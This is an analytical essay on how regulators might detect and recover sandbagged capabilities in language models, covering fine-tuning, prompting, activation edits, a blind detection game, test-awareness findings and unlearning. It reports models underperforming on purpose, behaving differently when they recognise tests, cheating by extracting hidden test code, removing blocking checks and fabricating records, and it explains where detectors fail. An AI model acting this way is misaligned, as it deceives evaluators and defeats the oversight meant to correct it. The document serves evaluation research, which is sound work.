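In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations. They tested these methods on password-locked models and on a tougher kind of planted model that they made with circuit-breaking, a training method that diverts a model's activations away from the ability. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan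 and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked in the hardest case, writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

Tests on larger models gave less clear-cut results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, instructed four open models with 20 to 70 billion weights to answer questions incorrectly. They tried to recover the correct answers either by putting five worked examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers to MMLU questions. They also tested the fine-tuned models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the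 fine-tuning scores are from the better conventional method for each model.

| Model | MMLU, told to fail | MMLU, five examples in prompt | MMLU, fine-tuned | WMDP, told to fail | WMDP, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 51 | 62 | 49 | 57 |
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 16 | 68 | 25 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 73 | 64 | 30 | 55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 20 | 74 | 15 | 58 |

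A tester who relied on these prompts would have missed most of the ability in Llama and Mistral, but on Qwen the prompt did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was also erratic, with Qwen's MMLU score varying between repeated runs by a standard deviation of 19 points. If a regulator fine-tunes a model once and sees no gain, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no hidden ability.

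Some of this concealment was visible with prompts alone. On a third test, of school science, Llama scored 6.5% when told to fail, whereas guessing among the four answers would give about 25%. A score that low almost always means that the model can usually identify the right answer and avoids it, or that it fails to answer in a readable form. A score far below chance is a warning sign, but a model that hid its ability more carefully would score about 25%.

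Prompting looked even better on models with the lock trained into their weights. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked versions of Mistral, one a raw model and one trained to follow instructions. With five examples in the prompt, the raw model answered 58% of questions correctly and the instruction-trained model 51%, while conventional fine-tuning reached only 39% and 21%. Writing the first words of the model's answer for it, which some interfaces allow, did almost as well as the examples. On the circuit-broken versions, fine-tuning reached 58% and 34%, against 27% and 28% for the five examples, though supplying the first words matched fine-tuning on the raw model.

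Fine-tuning's poor results on the password-locked models seem to conflict with the 2024 study and with Le and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The number of examples may explain much of the difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

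Le and colleagues also found a method that needs access to internals but no training. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it concealed its ability, and used the average difference as a direction in activation space. At a few layers, they then set the model's position along that direction to its honest value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. They think steering had failed because its push was too small to cross a threshold. The score stays low until the edit passes a certain point and then jumps.

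However, a tester needs examples of the model behaving honestly. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got these by using the password, which a regulator would not have. A few known honest answers might serve instead, but the directions differed between models told to underperform and models trained to do so, so a tester cannot reuse one direction for every model. The edits also failed on circuit-broken models. On this evidence, access to internals is an alternative to fine-tuning when the tester already knows something about how the model conceals its ability.

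### Revealing an ability or teaching it

If a model shows a dangerous skill after fine-tuning, the company can reply that the regulator taught it the skill. That reply fails when researchers hid the ability in the model themselves, because they know it was there. It is harder to dismiss for a real model because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training.

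Fine-tuning a model to test for an ability can easily teach it that ability. Redwood Research's post on elicitation gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever the prompt contains "2024", which the post suggests would probably work even on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Testers can avoid this problem by training on tasks that look different from the test. But a model that conceals only its most sensitive abilities could then cooperate during training and still underperform on the test. Any demand for training access has to address both problems.

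One useful sign is how many examples the gain needed. A single program cannot teach a model to program. Donoway and colleagues explain why it can still transform a score. A trained model may have several plausible ways to respond to a question, and one example can show which is wanted. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply with "4" or with "a simple addition problem", and both are correct. They measure what a model absorbs from training by comparing its loss on each example, just before it trains on that example, with the final model's average loss on new examples:

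EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

EDL stands for excess description length. ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's losses on four examples are 5, 1, 1 and 1 bits and its final test loss is 1. It has absorbed 4 bits, all from the first example, as one would expect if that example had uncovered an ability. If the losses had been 5, 5, 4 and 4 and the final test loss 4, the model would have absorbed 2 bits and would still be poor at the task. A skill with many separate parts takes many examples to learn, and in the EDL analysis the information absorbed per example rises as the training set covers more of those parts.

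Part of a quick gain may come from the model learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. Their evidence here consists of proofs and simplified models of learning, and the measure depends on the training method, so a regulator could not use it as a ready-made test.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* takes a related approach by counting how many weights have to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a raw model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits per weight, a hundred weights hold 200 bytes, about two sentences of text, and it would be hard to fit a new skill into that. Ten thousand weights hold 20 kilobytes, which makes it less certain that the skill was already in the model, and part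 of the improvement could again be due to format.

Quick recovery through fine-tuning is evidence that a model already had an ability, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that it did not. In the 2024 study, the multiple-choice ability was already present, yet bringing it out took hundreds of examples.

Another sign that the model already had a capability is that fine-tuning also improves its performance on tasks the training did not cover. In the table above, fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions raised Llama's score on hazardous knowledge from 15% to 58%. The training contained little or nothing about weapons, so most of that knowledge must have been in the model already. Le and colleagues provide even clearer evidence, because they derived their activation edit from school science questions and it brought out hazardous knowledge that the model had been withholding. The edit was the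 same for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers.

In these models, one mechanism held back many abilities, so removing it freed them all. A model that concealed a single ability might show no spread. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model conceals only its ability to collude with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training would not bring out that ability.

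The last comparison is with a weaker model trained on the same data. If the weaker model gains as much, the data probably taught the skill. The 2024 study includes a rough, unplanned version of this comparison. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, more than 350 in programming, and it remained a weak programmer, whereas the locked DeepSeek model recovered most of its skill from a single demonstration. However, the demonstrations came from different sources, and the models differ greatly in size. A more capable model may also learn faster without hiding anything, so a regulator should choose a comparison model as similar as possible to the one under suspicion.

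Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's poor answers, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Poor answers cannot teach a model to give better ones, so these gains suggest that the models already had some ability they had not been showing.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator suspects that a company's new model is concealing a skill at finding security flaws in software. The regulator has 200 test tasks on flaws in web applications and 200 on flaws in firmware, the software built into devices. It also has 16 worked solutions, all for web applications, and can use an older model of similar size from the same company. The scores in this example are invented, and each is the percentage of tasks solved.

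| Invented test | New model, ordinary prompts | New model, 16 solutions in prompt | New model, fine-tuned on the 16 | Older model, ordinary prompts | Older model, fine-tuned on the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 | 17 | 58 | 11 | 19 |
| Firmware | 8 | 10 | 41 | 7 | 9 |

Fine-tuning on only 16 examples raises the new model's web score by 46 points and the older model's by 8. On firmware, which the examples did not cover, the new model gains 33 points and the older one 2. These differences are too large to be explained by luck in the choice of tasks, since the standard error of a 58% score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points. They might still be due to luck in the training run, given how much Qwen's results varied, so the regulator should repeat the fine-tuning several times before relying on the result. If it holds, the new model probably had most of this skill before fine-tuning.

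The column with the 16 solutions in the prompt shows that supplying the same information through ordinary queries raises the web score by only 5 points. Without this column, the company could say that the regulator never gave prompting a fair try, and the results on Qwen and the password-locked Mistral models show that this could well be true. If the score in that column were 55%, the regulator would have found a dangerous skill without needing to fine-tune anything.

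Now suppose that the new model reaches 58% only after training on 3,000 solutions, that its firmware score rises from 8% to 9%, and that the older model goes from 11% to 51% on the same data. The company's objection would then be a good one, because the training takes many examples, the gain barely extends to firmware, and the older model, which nobody suspects, improves nearly as much.

Real results may fall between these cases. The new model might rise to 58% on web applications after 16 examples while its firmware score stays at 8% and the older model's score barely changes. That could mean the new model already had one narrow skill that prompting had not revealed, or that it learns faster than its predecessor. The regulator could then fine-tune a fresh copy on 16 solutions that have the right layout but do not work. If that copy reached 35%, the 23 points above its original score could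 not have come from skill taught by the examples. Some of them might come from the layout, which the regulator could check by describing the layout in a prompt. The regulator could run all of these tests through the company's fine-tuning service, if the service accepts the training data and offers both models.

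## Models that perform differently when tested

The regulator in the invented example learned that the new model probably had the skill already, but not why it had scored so low under ordinary prompts. The cause could be clumsy prompting, or the model could have performed worse because it was being tested.

Sandbagging hides a model's true ability during an evaluation, which makes its score too low. It can happen without scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out that a developer can cause it by accident, for example with training that removes a dangerous skill only superficially, and that a dishonest developer could deliberately train a model to do it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may not affect the model's behavior, or it may make the model behave better or worse than in ordinary use. Cheating means getting credit for a task without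 doing the work, by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. It can make a model look far more or far less able than it is, depending on how the tester scores the cheating.

Recognising a test and cheating on it are separate behaviours, though people often discuss them together. A model can recognise a test and still do its honest best, or cheat without any sign of recognising the test. A regulator needs different evidence for each behaviour, and often different access to the model.

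### A blind test of detection

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published a blind test of whether skilled people can catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to work out which ones, and on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had made them.

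The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, expert-level science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the red team supplied a secret trigger, as with the password-locked models described earlier. An honest model could score at most 5 points below the model it came from. The red team built the sandbaggers to resist detection and gave several of the models harmless quirks that might look suspicious. To win, the blue team had to report at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confidence that each honest model was, with evidence that the referee found clear.

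| Model | What it did | Blue team's confidence that it sandbagged, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people. It could read transcripts, try any prompt and run probes on the models' activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than the average result from tossing a coin. It suspected all three honest models and wrote in its report, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably exaggerated some of this confidence, because the rules rewarded firm answers.

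Most of the wrong verdicts came from prompting. The team expected a sandbagger to gain more from a new prompt than an honest model would, so it tried worked examples and sixteen different system prompts, including some that should not help any model, such as Bible verses. Honest models often gained just as much. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the team could not calibrate its results against its small honest reference model. Cedar gained less from prompting than the reference model did. Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking puzzles correctly suggested sandbagging, but many other clues were false.

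Reading transcripts also misled the blue team. An AI agent that the team used to read them flagged Baobab partly because the model's score on the science questions, 49.9%, was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the reference model, padded to look larger. The team had access to the reference model but still found Yew's mistakes suspicious, because it expected a larger model to do better.

The probes did better than the team realised. The team trained them to tell apart activations recorded when a model was told to pretend to be honest and when it was told to pretend to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were more consistently high across tasks than any other model's. But Baobab's quirks also set off the probes, and the probe for Oak failed the team's validation check. The team had no firm way to tell a good probe reading from a bad one, so it relied mostly on its prompting results.

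Phase two added 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune on up to 16 correct solutions written by a stronger model. The team usually trained repeatedly on a single solution and kept the best result. Training Cedar on one solution from the task under test raised its score above the one it reached with its trigger, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team used the same method to clear Maple. However, it also gave up its one correct verdict from phase one, that Oak was sandbagging. It fine-tuned Oak on programming and reasoning, saw no gain on the hacking puzzles, and lowered its confidence to 49%. It ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking solution. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

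The blue team's final result was two correct out of five. The team had the models' weights throughout, and only the rules stopped it from training the models in phase one. The test therefore gives little support for demanding the weights themselves. Fine-tuning on one example exposed Cedar, and a company's own service could do that for an outsider. The team missed Oak because it ran short of time.

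### Why removing underperformance is easier than detecting it

A single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models on every task where they had been underperforming, yet the blue team still could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. Removal succeeds if no model finishes below its true ability, even if honest models improve along the way. Detection also has to avoid accusing honest models, which was difficult because they improved too.

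Fine-tuning on one science solution raised Baobab's score by 10 points, and one reasoning solution did the same for the reference model. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating the game in the demonstration. The 10-point gains are close to the 13 points Oak was hiding on the hacking puzzles. Oak's measured gain was about 35 points, nearly three times what it had hidden, so a large gain does not show how much a model was holding back.

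Gains on other tasks were also a poor guide to whether a model was concealing an ability. A single programming demonstration improved the honest reference model's reasoning by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. Such a gain still suggests that the model already had the ability, but not that it was hiding it.

This mostly helps a regulator that wants to know what a model can do, because the regulator only has to find out whether a skill is there, not prove that anyone or anything intended to hide it. But the demonstration has to come from the right task. Oak concealed one narrow ability, and training on other tasks did not reveal it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either, although other researchers had found that it could. A regulator worried about hacking therefore needs a correct solution to a hacking problem, and for some dangerous work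 nobody may have one that is safe to use or good enough.

Fine-tuning on a demonstration may also work poorly on a model that reasons at length before answering, because another model's solutions can disrupt how it works through problems. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but a model could deliberately withhold the good attempts that training would reinforce, as the locked models in the 2024 study did by default in mathematics. The blind test did not examine whether any model would do this, or would cooperate in training but still underperform elsewhere.

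### How far the blind test generalises

The test was probably harder than real life in some respects and easier in others. The red team trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, so they did so without writing out any reasoning that testers could read. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the testers' methods. The researchers did not let the red team train models specifically to defeat probes, although earlier work suggests that this is possible.

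The blue team did much better in a trial game with simpler models and only 40 person-hours than it did in the final game. It caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, suspected the other after prompting, and accused none of the honest models, which had no quirks built in to mislead anyone. An ordinary company's model might be closer to the models in the trial game than to those in the final one, though real models have quirks too.

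The blue team also worked under rules that would not bind a regulator. It could not compare the suspect models with each other or try to identify the models they came from. A regulator could ask a developer for an earlier version of its model and that version's test scores. These would have given the blue team a much better baseline than a small model from another source.

Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, Llama-3.3-70B, and all the tasks had clear right answers. Ten models and one blue team are also far too few to estimate a miss rate, which would need a larger set of planted models such as AuditBench. After the game, the researchers tried other methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. One method added random noise to a model's weights, in case this disrupted the sandbagging. The best score under noise was on average 9% above the starting score where a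 model was sandbagging and 4% above it where it was not, a difference too small and too inconsistent to distinguish the two cases.

### Released models that recognise tests

For commercial models, the evidence comes from developers and outside testers who noticed that a model's output mentioned the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an automated auditor, an AI agent that puts a model into hundreds of invented situations to see whether it misbehaves. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected on the grounds that the situation looked like a test or a trick.

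Two outside organisations saw something similar before release. UK AISI found that an early version of the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that the model unambiguously referred to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The two organisations' rates differ so much because they used different scenarios, and AISI warned that its absolute numbers do not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

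These figures measure how often a model mentions a test, not how often it recognises one. When AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 directly to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Those models may have been just as able to spot a test but less likely to mention it. Anthropic also raises the possibility that earlier models recognised fictional scenarios and played along. A regulator therefore could not conclude much from a transcript that doesn't mention testing.

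To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations. They picked 14 directions in activation space that seemed to represent ideas like fakery, fiction or being under test. They found some of these by comparing activations on pairs of sentences, one describing a scenario as fictional and the other as real. They then pushed the model away from one direction at a time while it worked through 100 scenarios that offered a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files.

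Without interference, Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and did nothing wrong in any of the 100 scenarios. Every push made it mention testing less often, and some made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Pushes of the same strength in ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was probably not caused just by disturbing the model. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without interference. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

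Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good conduct depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also really improved. The experiment cannot settle this completely, because the directions might have mixed the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, and pushing the model along them might also have weakened its reasoning. Still, access to internals revealed something about a closed commercial model that no prompt had revealed, which is useful support for a regulator who has to show that such access would work. The developer's own staff ran the experiment and could choose which directions to try.

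All of these scenarios tested what a model chooses to do, whereas a regulator looking for a dangerous capability needs to know what it can do. The figures are weaker evidence on that question than they appear. In a small review of transcripts from its own tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was being deceptive or recognising the tests. Apollo, however, found that the early version strategically underperformed when clues in the prompt suggested that the developer would remove the skill if the model scored highly. This is sandbagging in a model that went on sale, although Apollo supplied the motive, called its findings preliminary and did not report how often this happened.

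### Why recognition can push scores either way

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so clearly recognised the scenarios as tests that the company did not trust its behaviour in them, according to the model's system card, which Willison quotes on his blog. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more than its predecessors, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company says the effect on behaviour has so far been modest.

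The pattern extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by the research lab Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the Chinese models. The companies behind these two usually publish their models' weights, so an outside researcher could repeat Anthropic's experiment on models like these without asking permission.

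Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, that compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though they were more likely to recognise that they were being tested. They mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

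The explanation seems to lie in what the models inferred the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen note that their matching of tests with real sessions was approximate and that six models are a small sample. Even so, the result shows that a regulator cannot assume test awareness makes a model look better, and has to find out which way the effect runs for each model and test.

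An outsider can sometimes show with prompts alone that a model behaves differently when tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the extra sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. On a flawed task from another benchmark, where nothing obviously invited a shortcut, Fable 5.2 still exploited the weaknesses. peralice describes the work as tentative, the product of a couple of days, and later withdrew the original title, which had called the model paranoid.

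This test measured honesty, but a regulator could use the same design to measure capability. It could run identical hacking tasks with and without a sentence that identifies them as a safety evaluation, and compare the scores. A sharply lower score with the sentence would be evidence of concealment in that model, obtained through ordinary queries. An unchanged score would mean less, because a model that recognises the test either way could underperform in both versions.

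### When cheating decides the score

Cheating poses a different problem, because it can make a measurement useless even if the model has the ability being tested. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

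METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the low estimate was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

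The same set of attempts can give very different success rates depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out. None of these is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, or it may have cheated because it could not. A tester who leaves the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, and loses data on long tasks, which are already few. The version of the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer.

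METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgment on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve its post. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

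Most of the problem was in the tasks, which weakens the case for deeper access. METR already had a version of Sol without its usual restrictions and could read its raw reasoning, which makes cheating much easier to spot. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks requires only queries, and having the weights would not fix a task whose answer the model can find in the test environment. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats.

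To cheat by revealing hidden tests or extracting hidden code, Sol had to find weaknesses in its test environment, a skill close to the hacking that some regulators worry about. An evaluator who scores such an attempt as a programming failure should also record the skill it demonstrated.

### Evidence about one model, and evidence of what is possible

It helps to sort these findings by whether the result would have been different if the model under suspicion had been harmless. The blind test would have come out the same, because its subjects were other models, which researchers had built to sandbag. It shows that a model can conceal an ability from a skilled team that has four weeks of one person's time and unlimited prompting, which is a reason to doubt any clean result from prompting. But like the lower-bound argument, it gives a regulator no reason to single out one company. It is more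 useful as evidence that a method works, since fine-tuning on the right task recovered the abilities that both sandbagging models were hiding.

Other findings do depend on the model. Apollo's observation is evidence about an early version of Sonnet 4.5, METR's is evidence about Sol, and the test with the extra sentence is evidence about Fable 5.2. Apollo's is the closest to what a regulator would need, because it concerns a lower score rather than worse conduct. But it is only evidence of what Sonnet 4.5 does when a prompt gives it a reason to hold back, not evidence that it held back in any actual safety test.

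Mentions of testing in a model's transcripts fall somewhere in between. They are evidence about that particular model, but weak evidence of hidden ability, because recognising a test can raise a model's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. A regulator could fairly use them to question a company's results on the model's conduct. To question the results on capability, the regulator would also need some sign that the model performs differently when it recognises a test.

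The lack of such signs is hard to interpret. METR was partly reassured by Sol's open misbehaviour, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable for a researcher but a poor basis for a legal demand, because no test result could clear a model if both cheating and its absence were suspicious.

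METR says evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, and that an ordinary test before release does not provide this access. According to METR, the reassuring evidence about Sol came from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model and from the incidents OpenAI chose to share. The model's weights do not contain these records, so a regulator with a copy of Sol could fine-tune it and read its activations but still not know what it had done inside OpenAI.

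OpenAI's own audits show how much the depth of a search can matter. Infobae reports that agents with a large computing budget for finding faults caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина, 2026) adds OpenAI's caution that such results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real use. The results still show that a particular model can misbehave in a particular way, which is what a regulator needs to ask further questions.

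Evidence about a particular model also goes out of date. OpenAI reports that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Anthropic found that when researchers suppressed recognition of tests, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often than the final one, and sometimes more often than Sonnet 4. The added sentence lowered the rate of cheating by 4 points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 points in Fable 5.2. A regulator who had tested the sentence on Fable 5.1 would have had good evidence that it had almost no effect on that model, but would still have had to repeat the test on Fable 5.2.

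## Whether a capability reached only by changing the weights counts as a risk

Suppose a regulator fine-tunes a company's model and a dangerous capability appears. The company may accept the result but object that its users can't reach the capability because they can't fine-tune the model. The company would then be disputing the second of the four claims, that the capability would matter. The strength of its objection depends on who else could fine-tune the model as the regulator did.

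### Who could change the weights

| Who | Model with published weights | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Closed model without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Can alter the model freely | Can retrain it within the provider's limits | Can only send prompts |
| Thieves | Have nothing to steal | Can alter it freely if they get a copy | Can alter it freely if they get a copy |
| The developer's staff | Can alter it freely | Can alter it freely | Can alter it freely |

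The company's objection does not apply to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two such models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune them for harm and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Yet *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety tests Meta reported before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include altering the models.

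The objection is much stronger for a closed model. The regulator would have to argue that a thief, an employee or a customer of a fine-tuning service could bring out the skill, or that some untried prompt would. An untried prompt is the most serious possibility because any user could enter it. The password-locked models were built to have a working prompt, but a skill that appears when a regulator fine-tunes a commercial model may have none.

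The EU's definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable harm, so the European Commission could rely on any of these routes. It would still have to explain why the route it relies on is foreseeable for the model in question.

### Models trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. In principle it protects better than refusal, since users cannot prompt a model to reveal knowledge it does not have. Che and colleagues tested whether unlearning actually removes the knowledge. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and used eight unlearning methods to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method during training and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

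They then tried to restore the knowledge in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering, changed the model's activations or weights, in some cases by fine-tuning. The test was the biology part of WMDP, on which guessing scores about 0.25. For each unlearning method, the table shows the version that lost the most of this knowledge while keeping its other abilities, and its score for conversation quality.

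| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology, after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation quality, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
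| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

A tester with only prompts would have concluded that most of these methods worked. Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking technique from the earlier experiments, cut the score from 0.70 to 0.26. The best prompt attack recovered about 5% of that loss, while the best tampering attack recovered about 91%. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but its models were barely fluent, so their resistance is of little use.

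The training had mostly hidden the knowledge without erasing it. A single step of fine-tuning on non-hazardous biology texts, which could hardly have taught the hazardous material, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A developer who publishes the weights of a model treated this way has therefore published most of the knowledge too. That knowledge is the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which is much less than the ability to guide someone through making a weapon.

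The comparison was not entirely fair to prompting, because Che and colleagues required each prompt attack to be a single text that worked on every question. This kept the prompts from forcing the right answers one by one, but a real user can adapt the prompt to each question. On the other hand, the two strongest prompt attacks used gradients to find their wording, which a tester with only query access to a closed model could not do directly. The team also tried prompts with many worked examples and prompts in other languages, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

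### Estimating what future prompts might find

For a closed model, the prompt scores in the table seem to be the relevant ones, since customers cannot tamper with the model. Che and colleagues argue that the tampering scores matter too, because they show how much capability a better prompt might one day draw out. They compare this to building design, where engineers test structures under greater loads than they expect them to carry.

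In the paper's tests, the better of two types of fine-tuning on biology texts matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If this pattern holds for other models, a fine-tuning result gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, including prompts nobody has invented.

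Che and colleagues also found that models that showed more knowledge after some kinds of tampering tended to show more when prompted. This held for the milder methods, such as small changes to activations, deleting the least important weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Fine-tuning on biology gave the highest scores, but those scores did not closely track the prompt results. A high score after such fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a prompt could do nearly as well. The gap between 0.28 and 0.66 for representation rerouting is an example.

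Tampering results helped to predict the most successful prompt attack. When Che and colleagues added them to the results of other prompt attacks, prediction accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Tampering results did not consistently help to predict the average prompt attack. These findings support using tampering to look for worst cases, but prompt results alone already gave most of the accuracy.

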